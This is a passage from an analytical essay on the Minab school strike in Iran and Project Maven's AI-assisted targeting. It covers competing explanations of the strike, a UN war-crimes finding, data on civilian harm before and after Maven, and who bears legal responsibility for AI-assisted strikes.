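The missiles seem to have worked. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN investigators concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both an errant missile and damage from an attack on the Guard compound. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, who had no inside knowledge of the strike, had told Military Times in March that the main problem was how close the base was to the school. If the UN investigators are right, that closeness mattered mainly because the two had once been a single site, and a weapon with a smaller blast would still have hit the school.

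### Competing explanations

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blame human error by the analysts who built the target lists. They say the analysts missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school, or failed to add this information to the database. Officials from the internal inquiry agree that the data were outdated, but they also blame the rushed planning, the cuts and too much reliance on AI.

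The inquiry officials were better placed than Albergotti to know what happened. His article appeared on 18 March, when the inquiry had just begun, and much of it describes how such a target would normally have moved through the system. His named source, Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned of people becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs". The inquiry later reportedly found something similar. Still, the inquiry officials are anonymous, and some may have disliked the cuts to the civilian-harm teams for other reasons.

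According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government does have primary responsibility for the data, but that staff who use tools like Maven often come to expect more from them than the contracts promise. Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed, but software that meets its contract can still contribute to a disaster if its users think it checks something it doesn't.

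The outdated listing was probably the main cause of the strike, because without it planners would have had no apparent reason to attack the building. The listing would still have existed without Maven, and the bombing in Belgrade shows that staff can approve a badly wrong target without AI. But slower planning might have left this site off the first day's list or given someone an hour to examine it. Reliance on Maven probably made the error harder to catch, though the published accounts don't show by how much.

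CNN's report about ignored warnings complicates this. If commanders knew the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway, it matters much less that Maven gave no alert. Both accounts could be true if commanders saw general warnings about old data while their staff relied on Maven to check individual sites.

The UN investigators reportedly found another cause. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, they wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, renewing the old listing would not have been enough, and someone should also have verified the intelligence about the commander, which may have been recent. This account is hard to reconcile with the simpler explanation of an outdated database, though planners could have believed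 both that the building was military and that the commander was there.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the date of the last image anyone examined, any warnings attached to the target, and what Maven displayed about them.

### Whether AI would have prevented the strike

Albergotti writes that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than the current human-run system. This argument has some merit, since the evidence was plentiful and public, and even a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

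But Maven already contained AI, including the language model Claude. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents for the system. Military Times says it also ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The school still became a recommended target. Albergotti's explanation is that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed sites already on a list. His argument therefore supports the claim that AI could have caught the error if someone had told it to check the site, given it recent images and been required to act on the answer. It does not show that more AI of the kind already in use would have helped.

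Palantir has since added such a check. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said this had already caught some anomalies. The new tools suggest that such a check was technically possible, though they do not prove that Palantir was at fault before. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have published how many outdated targets the check finds or how many false alarms it gives, so how well it works is unknown.

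Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are outdated, and the tool flags 8 of them along with 10% of the 990 sound ones. Staff then receive 107 alerts, of which 8 are real, and no alert for the other two outdated targets. Examining every alert at half an hour each takes about 54 hours, which a large headquarters can manage. But people who see 99 false alarms for every 8 real ones may start dismissing alerts without much thought.

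The sources the tool searches are just as important. If it rereads only the main database, it may find no inconsistency in the record of a site that has always been listed there as military. To catch the Minab error, it would have needed the 2019 note, a recent image or the school's website. A fair test would use old files on other targets, whose true status the testers know but the tool's developers do not, because the developers already know what went wrong at Minab.

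The new tools could also lead staff to check less themselves. In February, some wrongly believed that Maven checked for outdated intelligence. Now it reportedly does, which gives them more reason to rely on it. And if CNN's sources are right that commanders ignored warnings before the strike, another alert would not have prevented it unless the alert also stopped the target from going forward.

### The war-crimes finding and the American response

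On 17 September 2026, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike, which it says killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

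The mission also held that the American failure to update the database and verify the target went "beyond mere negligence". In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* reports that the mission faulted American forces for not consulting public information that would have identified the school. According to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, the mission also pointed to statements by Trump and Hegseth that gave less priority to protecting civilians.

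Awareness of the risk is probably the hardest part to prove. People who believe that a building is a barracks may be careless without knowing that they are endangering a school. The 2019 note shows that one analyst knew about the changes, but not that anyone who approved the strike did. If commanders ignored warnings about old data, the mission's case is considerably stronger. The mission had to work without evidence from the US government, which did not respond to its requests for information. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission's 18-page report is not binding, as the Hindustan Times notes, but prosecutors could eventually use the findings in an international court.

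The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and that the administration had withdrawn from the council. In AP's account, neither addressed whether American forces had mistaken a school for a base.

Trump had already said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us," more than a month after Cooper linked the strike to an American missile. Cooper told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. That might explain why American forces targeted the compound, but not why they aimed at the school.

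### The unpublished Pentagon report

Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Reuters reported on 5 March that a first internal review had found American forces likely responsible. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. CNN's sources said that he submitted his findings in April, but that officials wanted to look further into mistakes going back years.

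Another standard review had not begun by early July. After a notable strike, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, almost always go through all the available intelligence to work out what happened. CNN's sources disagreed about why nobody had ordered the review. One said it could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of June 2025. The agency's assessment of that month's strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims about the damage, and its director later lost his job.

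The secrecy may have done direct harm. Sources told CNN that Central Command had let only a few officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes against Iran and could have used the information. If other old listings contained the same kind of error, the people approving new targets needed to know within days.

In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the strike. The House members asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked. In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week. In September, Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cites the strike, the cuts to civilian protection, and his removal of senior military lawyers.

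In mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg article based on unnamed sources. Those sources also said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official said it was still going on. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had apparently not released the report.

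A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. As described, the provision would have little force while the Pentagon can say the investigation is still open.

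## Measuring whether AI has reduced civilian harm

Whether AI protects civilians depends on how often a force attacks as well as on how carefully it does so. The total is a simple product:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a month and kills 50 civilians. AI then helps it halve the deaths per strike, but also helps it find enough targets for 300 strikes a month. It now kills 75 civilians a month. A force that triples its strikes has to cut deaths per strike by two-thirds to keep the total from rising.

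Supporters who quote the rate and critics who quote the total can therefore both be right about the same war. Supporters can also argue that extra strikes save lives by ending a war sooner. That may sometimes be true, but it is very hard to check, and a general could use it to justify almost any increase in bombing.

### What happened with guided weapons

People had similar hopes for guided weapons, which land much closer to their aim points than older bombs. The monitoring group Airwars examined the 20 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan mostly used such weapons. It counted at least 91,340 declared American strikes in seven conflict zones and estimated that they killed between 22,679 and 48,308 civilians, or 0.25 to 0.53 per strike. A force that uses accurate weapons often enough can still kill tens of thousands of civilians. The count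 doesn't show that guidance failed to help, though, because unguided bombs might well have killed many more.

Official counts of civilian deaths are much lower than independent estimates. The US military acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times examined the Pentagon's files and visited more than 100 places where strikes had killed or injured civilians. It found hundreds of uncounted deaths and many allegations that the military had dismissed with little investigation. A military that relied only on its own count could easily underestimate the harm its strikes caused.

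Drones in Afghanistan carried the same guided weapons and targeting sensors as the crewed aircraft they replaced, according to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Kelly reports in *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft* that Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA studied strikes there from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Lewis found that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" than strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties per engagement. The crews may have had different kinds of mission, so this wasn't a fair test of drones. Still, a tenfold difference between aircraft with the same weapons suggests that how a force uses a weapon can matter far more than the weapon's accuracy.

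CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on more than 2,000 incidents and finds that most involved poor knowledge of the civilians in the area. Staff failed to notice people near the target, mistook civilians for fighters, or did not recognise humanitarian work. CNA groups these failures together, so its finding doesn't show how often misidentification alone was the cause. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a study of American counterterrorism strikes, separates misidentified targets from undetected civilians, secondary explosions, and civilians who enter the area after the weapon is launched. A more accurate weapon would do little about most of these problems.

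American forces have reduced civilian harm without AI. In Afghanistan, they began tracking incidents in late 2008, and CNA analysed the records for patterns. It found, for example, that crews had become more careful about bombing compounds but still struck gatherings outdoors. Some strikes began in self-defence but continued after the danger had passed. After commanders changed their orders, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. CNA reports that harm per operation also fell where it could be measured, so less fighting does not fully explain the improvement. CNA had advised on the changes, so it has a reason to judge them favourably. Even so, this is better evidence than anyone has published that AI in targeting reduces civilian harm.

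### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of an early use of AI. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017, a date taken from Manson's reporting. Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in an online register of AI incidents, quotes the article on the 79 deaths. The last row was calculated by division.

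| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Strikes rose 2.4-fold and deaths per strike rose 1.3-fold, so deaths rose 3.2-fold. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. To hold deaths at 25, American forces would have needed to cut the rate to 0.16 deaths per strike.

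Harmful strikes became more common, rising from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). They apparently became no deadlier, killing between two and three people each on average in both periods.

These numbers are small. Suppose 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the true risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. The number of strikes clearly rose, but the evidence that an average strike became more likely to harm civilians is fairly weak.

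The counts also depend on which deaths are reported. Airwars uses official statements, local news, photos, social media posts and military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). It may miss deaths in remote areas, and it may have found more deaths as it paid Somalia more attention. Common Dreams gives Airwars' range for civilians killed in Somalia since 2007 as 92 to 167, but the minimums in the table add up to 104 for just four of those years. The two counts may treat disputed reports differently. Airwars should explain the difference, because a change in what it counts could also change the rate per strike.

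### What else changed in Somalia

Nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to strike. Under the previous rules, they needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. According to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, Donald Bolduc, who commanded American special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, said this required evidence from sources such as informants, live video and intercepted communications.

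The new rules could explain both more strikes and more harm per strike, even if AI had no effect. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of US Africa Command, said the rules let the military pursue targets faster, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. A participant in the campaign told the outlet that there was almost no quality control on the vetting of strikes. He said a target in Afghanistan normally had to pass five tests, and that the requirements were lower in Africa. The Intercept article also mentions that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors.

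These causes are hard to separate because about eight of the 24 months before Maven already fell under the looser rules, so the earlier figures mix the two policies. It would be fairer to compare only those eight months with the months after Maven arrived. Anyone with Airwars' dated records could do this, but with so few strikes the result would be very uncertain.

Other war zones offer only a limited comparison. The Intercept (2025) reports that civilian casualty counts also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed the targeting rules. A rise in so many places suggests that policy was the main cause. But Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, so we can't use those two countries to estimate what would have happened without it.

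Nobody outside the military knows which strikes in Somalia involved Maven, because that information is classified. Maven could have had little influence on them. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes less than 10%, and analysts soon stopped using the early software. The models should have worked better in Somalia than in most places, because the developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But if analysts still ignored the software's detections, the comparison measures the effect of software that hardly anyone used.

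Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a weaker claim than saying it increased harm. AI could have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more. But the figures make it unlikely that AI's protective effect was large enough to outweigh everything else. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the Bot Mutiny summary of its reply contains no figures on civilian harm. All this concerns software from 2017 to 2019, so it is poor evidence about Maven in 2026.

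Repeating the analysis for today's software would be harder in Somalia. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

### The case that AI can protect civilians

The strongest argument for AI starts from the known causes of civilian harm and looks for software that could address them. CNA suggests four uses to begin with:

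- Watching the area around a target and alerting staff when people arrive, because crews tend to fixate on the target itself.
- Comparing the images behind a collateral damage estimate with newer ones. An extra car outside a house may mean that a family is visiting.
- Noticing that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following, for example after two cars pass each other.
- Recognising protective symbols such as the red cross. Many modern sensors work in infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder to see.

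All four of these only add a warning, and they address a lack of knowledge about civilians, which CNA found to be the problem in most incidents. CNA also argues that protecting civilians need not weaken an attack, because a force that makes fewer targeting mistakes hits more of its intended targets.

There is little evidence so far that AI tools meant to reduce civilian harm work. Australian forces have field-tested software that recognizes protective symbols, and CNA reports that the tests showed it to be useful. CNA also reviewed the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 and thought that several of its proposals for using AI to protect civilians might have helped, though it acknowledged that the idea needs much more work. According to Marguiles, the US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the strike, and software analyzing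 the same poor video might have missed the same things.

RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) similarly proposes using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind modern chatbots, to find signs of danger to civilians that people overlook. One of its examples is a team that analysed social media during training and steered soldiers away from an ambush. This example shows that such analysis can protect troops in an exercise, but not that it can find civilians in a war.

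CNA's greatest doubt is whether militaries want these tools. It sees no sign that they choose equipment for how well it protects civilians. They bought guided weapons to hit targets more effectively, and any benefit to civilians was incidental. If they buy AI for the same reason, the number of strikes may grow faster than the harm per strike falls.

### Records and comparisons that could answer the question

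Marcus, in *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, argues that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies civilian harm empirically. The records for such a study need not be elaborate. In Afghanistan, the international force used a spreadsheet that listed each incident's date, time, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. A modern version would have to include every strike, harmful or not, and a few more columns:

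- The AI tools and software versions that staff used, and what they used each one for.
- The rules of engagement and the type of target.
- The civilian harm that planners expected, and the harm that investigators later found.
- Any warning from the software, and what staff did about it.

Staff should fill in the columns on AI at the time of each strike. The US military could not later say whether it had used AI in one 2024 strike in Iraq, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven* ("Project Maven").

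The records should also cover cancelled attacks, because a study of only completed strikes would miss the harm avoided when a warning led staff to cancel. Someone would need to check whether civilians had really been at the target, or false alarms would count as lives saved. The people who investigate harm should not know which strikes involved AI, so that their opinion of the technology can't influence the count.

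Comparing AI-assisted strikes with all the others would still mislead if staff used AI mostly for tanks in open country. A better method is to compare changes over time. In an invented example, a force loosens its rules for strikes everywhere but gives AI to only one of two regions. The share of strikes that harm civilians rises from 14% to 20% in the region with AI and from 14% to 24% in the other. Although harm rose in both, AI may have prevented a further rise of four percentage points in the first region. This conclusion holds only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both regions without AI.

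It may be too late to compare American headquarters that use Maven with ones that don't, because the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). Researchers can still study new features, such as the check for outdated intelligence that Palantir reportedly added after the Minab strike. Without removing any existing safeguards, a force could randomly choose which headquarters get a new warning tool first and compare them with those still waiting.

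The study would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of harmful strikes, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need more if strikes from the same headquarters tend to go wrong in similar ways. The 217 strikes in Somalia over four years were too few, but the war with Iran produced more than enough.

Researchers should report the number of strikes alongside the rate of civilian harm. If headquarters with the new tool harm civilians in 15% of strikes instead of 20%, but strike twice as often, they carry out 50% more strikes that harm civilians. The researchers would have to find out whether the tool led to the extra strikes or commanders had already planned them.

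A force can publish totals for strikes with and without AI without revealing which strikes used it, so secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report on civilian harm. In its latest report, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Congress could require the next report to include the number of strikes and the civilian harm for each AI tool, and could let independent auditors check a random sample against the classified files.

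## Establishing who is responsible and under which rules

Figures for thousands of strikes can show whether a force is protecting civilians better, but not who is responsible for a particular death. Software cannot stand trial or pay compensation, so an inquiry has to examine the state, the officer who approved the attack, the commander and the developer. Each faces a different legal test, and AI makes some of these tests much harder to meet than others.

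### The state

In theory, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol makes each side in a war responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A claimant has to show that the state's forces carried out the attack and that the attack broke a rule, but not that anyone committed a crime. Using AI doesn't change who carried out the attack, because targeting software is a tool of the force that uses it.

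It is harder to settle whether the attack broke a rule. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, but a government can argue that it was reasonable to rely on well-tested software, even though the software was wrong. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who cannot anticipate how a system will behave lacks the information the law requires, even if the attack harms nobody. It also argues that a force cannot choose an AI-enabled method that leaves little time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. Investigators may find the argument about time easier to use, since a written order to speed up is simpler to find than proof of how well anyone understood a model.

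Coalitions also complicate the question of which rules apply. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a hypothetical case in which an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has recommended with a score of 0.94. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia would be responsible for its commander's decision regardless of who built the software. The ally could share responsibility if it knowingly helped with an unlawful attack.

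Even a strong claim may have no court that can hear it. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

### The person who approved the attack

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, convicting an officer of a war crime for an attack that harmed civilians requires proof that the officer meant to attack civilians, or launched the attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the officer lacked that intent or knowledge. An officer who believed an AI system's plausible but false identification of a farmer as a fighter did not mean to attack a civilian.

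The First Additional Protocol uses "wilfully" instead. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read this to include recklessness (knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway) but not negligence. The choice of test can therefore decide a case involving AI. Suppose software gives three men scores of 92, three officers approve strikes on them, and all three men turn out to be farmers.

- The first officer watched the video, checked a separate source and found nothing wrong. This was a reasonable mistake and not a crime.
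- The second officer opened nothing, because the software was usually right. This was probably negligence, which an army can punish as a breach of duty but which is not normally a war crime.
- The third officer had read a warning that the model often mistook farm tools for rifles, and approved the strike without looking. A court that accepts recklessness could convict this officer.

The software's log might show the same click in all three cases.

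Automation bias makes recklessness even harder to prove. An officer who trusts the machine completely is not aware of taking a risk, so the officers who overtrust it most can look the least reckless. Officers trained in how the software fails should be more careful, and they will find it harder to claim later that they did not know the risks.

American practice has leaned towards requiring intent for a war crime. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. The UN mission that examined the Minab school strike applied a broader test when it found that the United States had acted recklessly.

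### The commander

Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. They can also be guilty of failing to stop or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, this applies if they knew about a crime, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures. The test in the International Criminal Court's statute is whether a military commander knew or "should have known" about the crimes. Both tests cover commanders who ignored evidence they had.

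A commander's liability for failing to prevent a crime depends on a subordinate having committed one. Software is not a subordinate in the legal sense, and if the officer who trusted it made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. If everyone in a headquarters sincerely trusts a bad system, this rule could therefore apply to no one there.

An inquiry can instead examine the commander's decision to use the system. Suppose a commander knows that one name in ten on a target list is wrong and lets officers approve strikes on 50 people without further checks. Each strike has a 90% chance of being aimed at the right kind of person, but the chance that all 50 strikes are aimed correctly is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The commander can therefore be almost certain that the method will lead to an attack on a civilian, even though no single approval looks likely to cause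 one.

Courts normally judge attacks one at a time, so this argument might not be enough for a conviction. But the commander's position is much weaker if a simple extra check would have removed most of the errors, or if the commander lowered the cut-off score to produce more targets.

### The developer

Engineers can be guilty of assisting a war crime, but the legal tests are hard to meet. The International Criminal Court's statute requires that they helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Other international tribunals have asked whether the helper knew the assistance would contribute to the crime and whether that assistance had a substantial effect on it. A programmer who trained a vehicle detector two years before a war would almost never meet either test.

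Some developers now work much closer to the fighting. An engineer who retrains a model overnight for a particular operation, as companies did for American forces in 2022, knows far more about how the military will use it than a developer working at a distance. That knowledge isn't evidence of a crime, but it weakens the argument that developers are always too remote to know what their software will do.

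Civil claims face other obstacles, at least in the United States. Relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner also sued companies that had helped build the Vincennes' Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992, largely because American law protects the government, and in this case its suppliers, from claims over combat. In a separate line of cases, American courts protect contractors that built what the government specified and disclosed the dangers they knew about. A supplier's liability can therefore depend partly on what it told the military about its software's weaknesses.

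### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the "responsibility gap" its name in 2004. He argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can control it or predict what it will do, and that nobody can fully do so with machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He considered three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity:

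- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose wrongly, and could not have predicted this particular choice.
- The commander did not choose the target either, and the more independently the weapon acts, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it.
- Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

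The usual reply is that the commander chose to use an unpredictable weapon and is responsible for that choice. We blame someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground, even though they could not predict which child it would bite. Sparrow had considered a similar comparison with artillery, whose crews accept that some shells will miss. He thought the comparison failed once a weapon chose its own targets, because its errors would no longer resemble a shell going astray.

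A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command. Even with responsibility assigned this way, a prosecutor has to prove that the person charged was at fault.

With decision support, a person always approves the attack, so Sparrow's argument applies less directly. But the fault may be spread across many people. An analyst may fail to update a record, a developer may overstate what a tool can do, a planner may set a tight deadline, and an officer may trust the result. Each failure might be too small to punish, even if together they caused a hundred deaths.

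The state remains responsible and armies can discipline people for negligence, so it may be too strong to call this a gap in the law. The more serious gap is in enforcement. As a remedy, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states be required to compensate victims of serious violations even if no individual had acted wilfully. This would help families without requiring courts to blame an individual, but a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense.

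### Two deaths in Syria and one in Iraq

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the Americans watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

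The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book. For almost seven years, the survivor, his lawyers and reporters could not ask what the software had shown the commander, because they did not know it was involved.

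If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so it would be a mistake to blame the deaths on a false detection. An inquiry would need to establish why the commander thought the vehicle was hostile. The account leaves open whether the commander had separate evidence or treated the alert itself as a sign of danger.

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in Iraq in February 2024 when an American strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find the targets. In 2025 the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

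Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports two answers a military spokesperson gave when Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part in the strike. The spokesperson first said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

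If investigators have no record of when staff used AI, they will find no indication of it even if staff used it, so finding none is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says none examined the technology used to choose the target.

A record might also show that AI had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death. Or it might show that software correctly identified the car as a lawful target, in which case investigators should ask why nobody saw him next to it. In January 2025, his family received a letter of condolence from the US Air Force's chief of staff that did not explain the circumstances or say whether anyone would be held to account. His brother says the family received no compensation from the US military.

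### The records an inquiry needs

An inquiry into one strike needs more detail than a study of thousands of strikes. The records have to show what each person knew at the time, because most of the legal tests depend on that knowledge.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The model's version, with a stored copy | Whether testers had seen this error before, and whether it happens again |
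| The images and other data the model received, with their dates | Whether the information was already wrong or out of date |
| The screen as the officer saw it, with scores and warnings | What the officer knew |
| A log of what each person opened, and for how long | Whether anyone checked the evidence |
| Any evidence that did not come from the software | Whether the attack was reasonable without it |
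| The approving officer's name and reasons, and any objections | Who decided, and whether they ignored a doubt |
| Orders about speed, daily totals and cut-off scores | Whether the commander made careful review impossible |
| The supplier's test results, instructions and fault reports | Whether the supplier hid a danger or the military ignored one |

The stored output is especially important for language models because they can give different answers to the same question. Investigators who only rerun the model may never see the sentence that misled the officer.

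An officer with 90 seconds cannot fill in a long form, but software can save most of these records automatically. The Cove suggests a spoken routine for the rest. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and where the data came from, and the commander repeats each item before deciding. The article also proposes that the legal officer ask whether evidence "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful. These routines would give an inquiry evidence to examine, though hurried staff could learn to recite them without thinking.

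The US military already labels or records AI use in other areas. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed with the information into the strike file, an investigator could at least tell that AI had contributed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a September 2026 rule that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use, but the rule does not cover people who approve strikes.

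Human Rights Watch gives several reasons why outsiders cannot understand an AI system's output. Some are technical, such as when nobody can trace how a model reached its answer. Others are secrecy, commercial confidentiality and poor documentation, which governments can do something about. They can show classified files to cleared investigators, include access to test results in contracts, and keep a copy of the logs outside the chain of command so that nobody involved in the strike can change it.

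### What national rules cover

Many of the best-known rules on military AI concern autonomous weapons. They would have done little about Lavender, where officers approved the targets, or about Maven's part in the strike on Minab.

US Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 without changing it radically, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including remotely operated armed drones, and requires realistic testing. It does not define "appropriate levels" or require a person to approve each attack, although the official who spoke to NOTUS described it as keeping a human in the loop.

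It is unclear how far the directive covers decision support. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out targets to an operator, so it can cover some software that is part of a weapon. A headquarters platform that serves many weapons fits the definition poorly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the software connecting the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring far more software under the testing rules, but it could slow updates to harmless parts of the same platform.

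On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum, NSPM-11, is also meant to speed up the use of AI and "preserve clear lines of accountability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the rush would weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would keep autonomous weapons and decision-support recommendations from causing attacks on friendly troops, and who was responsible for reducing the risk to civilians from both. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to require human judgement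 by law.

A Senate defence bill would set some of these rules. It would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This ban plainly covers decision support, but the bill doesn't explain what that judgement involves. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

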